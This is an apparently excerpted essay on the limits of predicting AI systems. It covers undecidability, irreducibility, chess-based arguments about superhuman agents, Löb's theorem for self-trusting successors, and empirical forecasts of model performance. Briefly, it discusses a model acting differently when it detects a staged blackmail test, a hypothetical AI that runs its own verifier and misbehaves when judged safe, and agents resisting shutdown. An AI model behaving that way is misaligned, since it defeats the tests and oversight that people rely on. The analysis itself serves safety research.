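50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

possible prompts of only ten tokens. At a billion prompts a second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. For some networks there are better methods. If a network uses only sums and the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, its inputs fall into regions where its output follows a single linear formula, so one calculation can cover a whole region. The attention layers of a language model do not divide up so neatly, and the number of regions can be enormous too.

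Limiting run time alone doesn't make it decidable whether a program will print X for some input. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and print X if P has stopped by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether any n makes it print X is the same as deciding whether P ever halts, because n can be arbitrarily large. Designers also need a limit on the inputs. Language models have one, but an agent may not.

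In their 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues note that a model which always halts can become part of an agent that never does when a scaffold runs it in a loop. A counter that stops the agent after 1,000 rounds would guarantee halting again. However, if the outside world could respond in any of 1,000 ways in each round, the agent could still have 10³⁰⁰⁰ different histories. They suggest that designers should aim for systems with about 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2 to the power of 1,000,000. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ states a second would need two weeks to check 2⁸⁰ states. Just 125 kilobytes of memory can be in the larger number of states, so this advice would exclude almost all modern software unless designers could prove that most of its states do not matter.

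### Computational irreducibility

Even when a program certainly halts, there may be no quick way to find out what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after a million steps any faster than by working through the million steps. The heated room described earlier is reducible. If its temperature above the outside air follows y(next) = 0.9y + 2, then after n hours it is

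20 + 0.9ⁿ × (y₀ − 20),

where y₀ is the starting value, and this takes hardly longer to calculate for a million hours than for one.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns and the rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row, so a general shortcut for rule 110 would be a shortcut for every program. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, treat it as the only one of the 256 that has been proved irreducible.

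Israeli and Goldenfeld then asked what happens if an observer ignores some of the detail, which physicists call coarse-graining. In rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and the result looks random. They grouped the cells in threes and recorded each group as 1 if all three cells were 1, and as 0 otherwise. Three steps of rule 146 on the cells then amount to one step of rule 128 on the groups, in which a group stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

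Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, so every run of 1s loses a cell at each end with every step. If the longest run in the starting row has 101 cells, no run of three or more will remain after 50 steps. We can predict this without calculating the 50 rows, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular cell will be 0 or 1.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 because of some deeper obstacle or because they lacked the computing power to search further. Not every coarse description is useful. For rule 110, one of them shows only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. That fact is trivial for the automaton, but a similar fact about a program would be useful to its designer if the pattern represented something important, such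 as a customer's balance.

Irreducibility therefore does not rule out forecasting some features of a system. People can predict a room's temperature without following individual air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) presents the challenge as finding the right level of description. AI designers face the same challenge, and the features they can forecast may not be the ones they care about.

It is also unclear how irreducible language models are. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one predict its next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This saves time only because the predictions are often right. So a small model can predict at least some of a large model's output, even at the level of single words.

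### Running a copy

Irreducibility does not stop a designer from running the system early. The bank can give a saved copy of its agent tomorrow's first request tonight, and the reply will be the same if the copy is complete and uses the same random numbers. (Small differences in how computers round numbers can spoil this, but engineers can remove them at some cost in speed.)

Running a copy of an agent shows what the original will do if it receives the same inputs, but many of an agent's inputs come from the world. Suppose the agent looks up an exchange rate and writes to a supplier. A test has to use a made-up rate and reply. If the test's reply is "yes" but the real supplier answers "out of stock", the copy and the original may act quite differently from then on. The designer would have to rerun the copy with the real reply, and by then the original may already have acted. The prediction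 failed because the designer lacked information about the supplier, so no theorem about programs is needed to explain the failure.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a test for harm would have to simulate the system in isolation so that the test itself harms no one. But isolation changes the system's inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in a staged blackmail scenario when researchers suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fake. Designers can learn more about what the agent will do from a more realistic test, but building one may require giving the agent access that they were trying to withhold.

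### A program that defies the forecast

The program D in Turing's proof does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Someone could easily build a version that trades shares. Before the market opens, it reads a published forecast of the probability p that it will buy. It then buys only if p is below 0.5.

Nobody can publish a good forecast for this program. If the forecast is 0.3, the program buys, and the Brier penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. If the forecast is 0.8, it does not buy, and the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. The best forecast is 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25, which is no better than forecasting a fair coin toss.

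However, the program is completely transparent and has only one rule. A colleague who reads the published forecast, works out what the program will do, and keeps the answer secret will be right every time. The obstacle to prediction is that the program takes the published forecast as an input, so it doesn't affect forecasts that the program cannot obtain.

A public forecast can also be accurate if the response to it is gradual. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the radio predicts a jam, so that announcing a probability of p makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.8p. If the radio announces 0.5, the true probability is also 0.5. At least one accurate forecast exists whenever the true probability changes without jumps as the announced one changes. This result doesn't apply to the trading program because its response jumps at 0.5.

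Designers therefore have to consider whether their forecasts reach the system. An agent with access to the web might read a published safety report about itself, and a future model might learn from the report in training. An agent could also compute the forecast itself. Melo and colleagues describe an AI that contains the code of its own verifier, runs it, and misbehaves if the result is "safe". The AI needs enough time and memory to do this, so an agent that must act within a second could not use a verifier that takes an hour to run.

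A verifier can avoid approving dangerous programs, even if the agent can run it, by approving a program only when it has found a valid proof of safety and otherwise returning "unknown". It can never approve the defiant AI, because approval would make the AI misbehave, which would contradict the proof. The designers would see "unknown" and leave the AI switched off, though they might also have to reject some safe systems for the same reason.

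### Capability and the theorems

Rice's theorem implies that no tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it will misbehave, however much computing power the tool uses. Related theorems show that no general method can find out what every program does within n steps in far fewer than n steps, because a programmer could use such a method to build a program that does the opposite of what the method predicts. Designers therefore have to give up at least one of three things: coverage of all programs, an answer in every case, or speed.

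Neither limit becomes stricter as systems become more capable. Rule 110, which is specified by just eight binary digits, can carry out any computation. No algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour, and the same is true of a spreadsheet with unlimited memory or an imagined superintelligence. If undecidability made the superintelligence unpredictable, it would make the spreadsheet unpredictable too. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use ordinary software every day without any formal guarantee, but doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. They may be right, but the theorems can't be the reason, because they apply equally to the spreadsheet.

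## Can designers predict a system more capable than they are?

Undecidability applies to a spreadsheet as much as to a superintelligence, so it doesn't show that capability itself makes a system unpredictable. The usual argument for that claim is that people who could always predict what a smarter system would do next would be as smart as the system. This argument grew out of an older dispute about whether a computer could surprise its maker at all.

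### Machines that surprise their makers

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Some readers concluded that a machine could never do anything unexpected. Turing (1950) replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he had not done enough calculation beforehand or had done it carelessly. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess can't find the best first move, even though the rules, in a sense, provide all the information needed.

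Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the answer for a number they had not tried. The program was not intelligent, and Turing could have used the code to work out any answer step by step. A system can therefore be unpredictable to its observers without being more capable than they are.

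Turing thought that a machine's behaviour could be partly predicted even when its exact output could not. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer of a differential analyser, a kind of analogue calculating machine, but it could give the right sort of answer. For the value of π, he suggested that it choose 3.14 with a probability of 0.55, 3.15 with a probability of 0.19, and so on, which forecasts the spread of the analyser's answers. He also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about its inner workings but might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

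In 1952, Ashby published an article titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" His answer relied on selection. An editor's introduction to Ashby (1956) explains that generating possible moves is easy and selecting the right ones is hard, so a program that does the selecting amplifies its designer's intelligence. Suppose a poor chess player who can recognise checkmate writes a program that randomly varies its own rules of play, tests the variants against one another and keeps the winners. After a million games, the surviving rules may well beat the designer. The designer can predict that the rules will be good at winning, but not which moves they will produce.

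By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that could beat him after some hours of learning. It scored each position on features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and adjusted the weight of each feature by comparing the games it had won with those it had lost. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued from such programs that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Samuel had chosen the features, but not the weights or the tactics that followed from them. People could still predict that the program would play the endgame clumsily, because it used the same strategy there as in the rest of the game.

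Wiener expected people to understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he worried that they would do so too late. A driver, for example, may see why the car is heading for a wall only after hitting it. An off switch is of little use if the overseer learns too late that it was needed. Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because the limbs send back no information about their position.

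Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History). He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that followed from them under rules the programmer had specified. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

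Samuel and Wiener could both be right about the checkers program. All its moves followed from its code and the games it had played, yet it still beat Samuel. Their real disagreement was over the subsidiary intentions. A programmer can specify the rules for deriving these intentions without knowing what the rules will produce, and assuming otherwise is the mistake Turing had described.

### A wall across the future

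Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Designers could then ask the machine what it would do instead of having to predict it themselves. That would work if they could check the answer. They might be able to check a mathematical proof, but advice whose effects take years to appear would be much harder to check.

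The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic about forecasting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction authors had been among the first to notice the problem, because their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". An author who isn't a genius can describe a character as one but can't write that character's best ideas.

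Vinge called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it is only faster than a human one and "strongly superhuman" if it also thinks better. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. With enough time, people could probably work out what a weakly superhuman mind would do, but a strongly superhuman one might use ideas they would never reach. Speed alone could still make prediction impossible in practice. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards, and who would therefore have about 2,700 years to plan an escape during each of the guards' days.

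Vinge (1998) later made a more modest claim in *Singularity*, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is easier to defend, because people can predict a good deal about things they do not understand.

### Naming the better player's next move

Yudkowsky set out the core argument in a series of posts about chess in 2008. Suppose a novice claims that she can always predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion.

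1. In any position in her own games, Anna can ask herself what Kasparov would play.
2. If her claim is true, her answer is always right.
3. She can therefore play the same moves as Kasparov.
4. She then plays as well as Kasparov.
5. Anna is a novice and doesn't play as well as Kasparov, so her claim is false.

This argument is valid if Anna has to predict every move, without help and in time to play it. She may still predict many of Kasparov's moves. For example, when he has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can name it. She might predict 38 of his 40 moves in each game and still lose every game because of the other two.

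In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that knowing one chess player is better than another helps him predict the result of a game, even if it doesn't help him predict the moves. To guess Kasparov's next move, he would look for the best move he could find himself, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". But because he knows Kasparov is better, he can predict that Kasparov will probably win if the two play each other.

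This combination is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. An observer of a more capable agent is unsure of its exact actions but fairly sure of the outcome it will bring about. The Elo rating system used in chess puts numbers on the second half. If one player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The last column below gives the best expected Brier score for a forecast of the winner, if no games end in draws.

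| Rating lead | Expected score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A spectator can often predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict that player's moves. Suppose the spectator can narrow each of the stronger player's moves to three equally likely options. The chance of predicting all 40 of that player's moves in a game is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁹. If the stronger player is rated 800 points above the opponent, the same spectator can name the winner 99 times in 100.

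How predictable the result is depends on the gap between the players, not on how strong they are. If both gain 400 points, E stays the same, and a match between two equally superhuman programs is as hard to predict as one between two equal beginners. Greater capability therefore makes it easier to forecast that an AI will beat people, but not which of several rival AIs will win. Elo ratings also come from thousands of past games with fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. An AI that manages a bank's investments has no such rating, and people may disagree about what would count as a win.

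In another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of unpredictability from randomness. Suppose a spectator gives Kasparov's four most plausible moves probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that these are well calibrated, so that he plays the 40% moves 40% of the time and so on. Now replace Kasparov with a program that picks moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator will find the program exactly as hard to predict. But it will choose Kasparov's move with a probability of only

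0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30,

or about 12 times in 40 moves, and it will probably lose to anyone Kasparov would beat. The two players are equally surprising move by move, but their results are quite different.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* turns the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

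The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision must be as smart as whoever made it. A designer can learn the system's decision by running a saved copy on the same input, without becoming any smarter. The designer and the copy together may be as capable as the superintelligence, but this doesn't contradict the definition of superintelligence, which compares the system only with people.

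Designers could also, in principle, predict a system's output by slow calculation. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word. A clerk who did one every second would correctly predict the first word after about 6,300 years, without understanding any of the calculation. As Wiener would have pointed out, that is too late to serve as a warning, but the proof has no time limit. With one, it would be a more modest claim about how fast people can calculate.

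People can also predict decisions from statistics. A patient who has had the same infection ten times can probably predict what the doctor will prescribe, despite knowing no medicine. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the patient can't predict all of the doctor's decisions from a record of familiar cases. But the proof shows only that each person will get at least one decision wrong, which could be one in a million. According to the paper's abstract, people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", which is a much weaker claim than that the system is unpredictable.

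The paper nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy repeats Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for the first kind, but the 2019 proof does not establish that completely safe AI is impossible. The program that blocks payments above £10,000 blocks them whether or not anyone predicted that the agent would attempt them. Designers can try to make an agent unable to do something without knowing what it will try. The proof does not show that such efforts must fail, though they may.

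*Unpredictability of AI* also suggests a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between observer and system. Noughts and crosses is a counterexample, because a skilful player's moves can be easier to predict than a beginner's. A good player with two marks in a line and the third square free will always complete the line, and even a weaker player can predict that, whereas a small child might put the next mark anywhere. The paper itself acknowledges the opposite exception, that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them if it searched among options they find hard to handle.

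Yampolskiy's own examples support the view that designers can predict outcomes. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero did not know what move their systems would make on each turn, but they correctly predicted that the systems would try to win.

### What designers can predict from a goal

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes a discussion that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Two of the replies challenged Vinge on prediction. In one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable after a singularity. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought economics would predict some of the behaviour of competing agents. He also pointed out that people will create the first superintelligences and can influence their values.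 Since a very capable agent can reshape the world to suit its values, anyone who knew those values could roughly predict what the world would become.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes a similar argument from chemistry, that no chemist, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

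History gives designers a reason to doubt their predictions about a more capable system. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated or resisted what people in the twentieth could do, even though their brains were much the same. They were wrong about what nature allows, and people today may be too. This reason for doubt is stronger in some fields than in others. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy very thoroughly, but nobody has a comparable law that limits how persuasive a conversation can be. A designer can therefore be much more confident that an AI won't build a perpetual motion machine than that it won't talk an employee into giving it a password.

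Bostrom's forecast about space does not depend on the superintelligence's final goals. The general idea behind it is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro later developed. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because energy, money, information and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose. Similarly, in chess, a grandmaster will rarely give away the queen for nothing, whatever the plan, whereas a beginner does this by accident. So a spectator can predict more confidently that a strong player will keep the queen.

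Another example, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI*, comes from Arbital, a website that explained ideas from mathematics and AI. People who found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy goes further and suggests that all intermediate goals reduce to one drive to become as intelligent as possible. That seems too strong, because becoming more intelligent takes time and resources, and an agent with only five minutes to book a train ticket would do better to use them for booking.

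To predict particular outcomes from an agent's goal, designers need the goal to stay the same and need to know it well enough. Suppose a spectator expects a chess player with an 800-point lead to win, but there is a probability q that the player has secretly bet on losing. A player who wants to lose can nearly always do so, so the chance of a win is about

(1 − q) × E.

With q = 0.1 and E = 0.99, the chance of a win is 0.89. Even if the player becomes so skilled that E is almost 1, the chance cannot exceed 0.9. As an agent becomes more capable, the forecast depends more on whether people are right about its goal. If a spectator is certain that the player wants to win and forecasts a win with a probability of 0.99, a deliberate loss gives a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

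Wiener gave examples of goals that people had stated correctly but not thought through. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt after it fills up with bottles nobody will buy. The owner could have predicted the large number of bottles, but had asked for the wrong thing. Wiener warned people to make certain that the goal they gave a machine was the one they wanted. He worried more about machines that learned strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

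Predictions based on instrumental convergence require less information, because it applies to agents with many different goals. But they still assume that the agent has some lasting goal and pursues it competently. Designers don't write a goal into a neural network's weights, so they have to infer one from its behaviour. The version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways, which makes it hard to say what goal, if any, a forecast should assume. If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next instead of serving a single purpose, reasoning from its goal won't predict them.

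If nearly every capable agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, designers can predict that theirs may resist shutdown, which is a reason to be cautious about building it. But they can't tell from this prediction how it would resist, and they may need to know that to stop it.

### Approving a design without foreseeing its actions

In 1950, Turing expected machines to help write their own programs and to predict the effects of changes to their own structure. If an AI designs a successor more capable than itself, it cannot predict all the successor's actions, for the same reason that Anna cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes what Arbital called Vinge's Principle, the conclusion that an agent has to approve another agent's design "without knowing the other agent's exact future actions".

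The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that works on a task while another part of it searches for mathematical proofs about the program itself. Its axioms describe its hardware, its current code, how its environment responds and the utility it tries to maximise. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search for something better.

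Such a proof does not have to list what the new program will do. A machine can prove that a faster sorting method always puts a list in the right order without knowing which lists the method will sort. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made the same point about smarter agents in their 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. In a passage quoted in *Unpredictability of AI*, they wrote that people may be able to predict the consequences of running such an agent "by inspecting its design", even if they cannot predict its exact actions.

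If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a proved improvement may make things worse, just as early stability proofs for adaptive controllers failed on machines that broke their assumptions. The Gödel machine may also run for a very long time without proving that any change is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, tests changes instead of proving that they help.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

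Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a deeper difficulty in designing an agent that could approve a successor built on the same principles, which could approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. They called this the tiling problem.

Suppose an agent uses a system of axioms and rules, T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. But it knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs T to prove, for every action, that

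if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

This seems harmless, since the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. However, the logician Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that a system like T can prove such a statement only about things it can already prove. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

To see why, suppose that T does prove □P → P.

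1. Using the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's proof, we can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". In symbols, T proves that S is equivalent to □S → P.
2. If T proves S, it proves □S → P. It can also check its proof of S, so it proves □S, and from these two it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □S → □P.
3. We supposed that T proves □P → P. Together with step 2, this means that T proves □S → P.
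4. But S is equivalent to □S → P, so T proves S.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves □S. By step 3, it then proves P.

Now let P be the statement "emptying the customers' accounts is safe". If T proves that P is true whenever T can prove P, then by Löb's theorem T proves P. If T proves the same for every action, it proves that every action is safe, and the agent would approve anything. A reliable T therefore can't provide the general guarantee, so the agent would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which it could not do.

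This obstacle would arise even if the successor were an exact copy of the agent on a faster computer, so it has little to do with the successor's greater capability. Like Rice's theorem, it limits one general method. It doesn't imply that the successor is dangerous or that nobody could have good reason to trust it. A human designer with a stronger set of axioms than T might still prove that the successor is safe.

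### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can also use stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, an agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, and so on. But an agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve only 100 generations of successors this way, and each generation can prove slightly less than the one before, even though it was supposed to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described constructions in which the sequence of successors never has to end, but regarded them as partial solutions.

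More trust in a successor can also cause problems. Suppose an agent achieves its goal if somebody presses a button on any day, however late. It proves that its successor will either press the button or make sure that a later successor does, so it leaves the job to its successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

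Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed these problems in 2015 under the name Vingean reflection, by which they meant reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms, without working out each of its decisions. The agents in their examples reach certainty through proofs, which makes the problems easier to state precisely, but real agents have to act on probabilities.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Soares and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where imaginary traders look for patterns that the prices don't yet reflect. The prices must adjust so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

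A logical inductor can trust its own later beliefs to a large extent. If it learns that its future self will give some statement a probability of at least 90%, it now gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. It avoids Löb's obstacle because it does not need to be certain that its future self is right. But this guarantee holds only in the limit as running time grows, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also concerns beliefs about mathematics, so showing that an agent can trust its successor's actions would require a further theory. If the agent has only 99% confidence in each successor, the doubt can build up over many generations, as it did with the chatbot's 100 changes.

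Fallenstein and Soares also considered an agent made of two parts. A complicated suggester proposes an action together with a proof that it is safe, and a simple verifier checks the proof before the agent acts. The suggester can be far more capable than the verifier, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The agent can also replace its suggester any number of times without having to trust the new one, since the same verifier still checks each action. Löb's obstacle returns only when the agent tries to replace the verifier.

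## Have AI models become harder to predict as they have become more capable?

A small verifier can check another program's proofs, but nobody knows how to write a verifier for most of what people ask AI models to do. Users therefore have to forecast how well a model will perform. Researchers have records of smaller and larger models attempting the same tasks, so they can test whether forecasting has become harder.

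Whether models have become harder to predict depends partly on who makes the forecast, since *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measures unpredictability by the score of the best forecaster within a given budget. A model can therefore become more predictable without changing if someone with more data finds a pattern in its failures.

### Forecasting success on each task

An assessor is a program that learns from test records to estimate the chance that another system will succeed at a task. It doesn't need to be able to do the task itself. An assessor for the bank's chatbot might learn only that the chatbot often fails when a question mentions two accounts, but that would be enough for the bank to send such questions to staff.

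*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents navigated to rewards. A forecaster who used only the average success rate of all the agents got a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than for predicting a coin toss. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.18. An assessor that also used the reward's size, distance and position reached 0.15, and adding every other known feature of the task barely helped. One agent, Sparklemotion, succeeded more often than another, Juohmaru, but its results were much harder to predict, so someone who can turn down unpromising tasks might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

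An assessor can also screen out requests that a model is likely to fail. In a test of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on data-tidying tasks, the assessor rejected any request with an estimated chance of success below 1%. Without the assessor, about 552 of every 1,000 requests succeeded. The assessor blocked about 206 of the 448 failures and only 8 of the successes, which raised the success rate on the remaining requests from 55% to 69%.

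The same test covered four sizes of GPT-3. The third column below is p(1 − p), the Brier score of someone who knows only the model's success rate, p.

| Weights in the model | Success rate | Brier score from the success rate alone | Brier score of the assessor | Brier score of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 52% | 0.249 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| 1.3 billion | 58% | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
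| 6.7 billion | 63% | 0.234 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| 175 billion | 69% | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.096 |

Every forecaster did better on the larger models. But the assessor removed between 42% and 45% of the error in the third column at every size, with no upward trend. Its forecasts improved because the larger models succeeded more often, and it got no better at identifying which requests would fail. The model's own confidence got slightly better at this, with the share of the error it removed rising from 51% to 55%.

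Using a model's confidence requires running the model first, and further training can make that confidence less reliable. OpenAI found in 2023 that training GPT-4 on human preferences had this effect.

### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

The most successful forecasts of models that developers have not yet trained concern training loss, the average penalty a model receives for its predictions of the next word. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, N, if the developers don't run short of text or computing power:

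loss ∝ N^(−0.076).

Increasing the number of weights tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Similar scaling laws hold for the amount of text and the computing power. In 2023, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A lower loss means the model is better at predicting text on average, but researchers can't tell from it which abilities have improved. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent" abilities, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, that were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these abilities.

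Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
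| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who gave the weakest model 100 sums would probably see no correct answers and conclude that it had no ability. If the developer scored individual digits or used many thousands of sums, they would see the improvement early enough to forecast the rest.

This explains well why some jumps took people by surprise, but the jumps still matter, since a customer who asks for a total needs all ten digits. In practice, it is hard to know in advance which smoother quantity to track. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues showed why this is hard even for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It will choose that option if the other three have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 50%. To forecast its score, developers have to forecast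 how it will divide its probability among the wrong answers, which they can't work out from the training loss.

People who forecast progress across the whole field have also made large errors. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with outstanding records gave it about 2%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

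In both cases progress was faster than people expected, but these errors don't show that any particular model was unpredictable. The forecasters also had to guess how much companies would spend and what new training methods they would find, whereas a scaling law takes both as given.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate below about one in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to get past this limit by using more information from each test. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply, even when it was far too small to show up in ordinary sampling, rather than recording only whether the model gave one. They then examined how the largest of these probabilities, p_max, grew with the number of prompts, n. To make forecasts, they assumed that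 −ln p_max falls as a power of n.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 prompts has a chance of one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of that chance, −ln p_max, has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the worst of a million prompts will produce the instructions about 6.5% of the time. Developers could estimate this before release, without having seen any harmful replies.

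The researchers reported successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method still assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. It would not reveal a phrase that works like the silent combination lock, because near misses would not raise the probability at all.

### Errors on easy questions

People often judge what a machine can do by how hard the task would be for a person. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested whether this method works for language models. The study compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open project BLOOM. The tasks were addition problems, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda. For each kind of task, the study used 15 wordings that a real user might choose.

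The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that survey participants would expect to get it wrong. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" into "acknowledgements" scores 97. They sorted the models' responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning a refusal or a reply that doesn't answer the question.

The models generally did worse on questions that people find harder, so human judgement was still somewhat useful for predicting their errors. But making models larger or training them to follow instructions did not make them dependable on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

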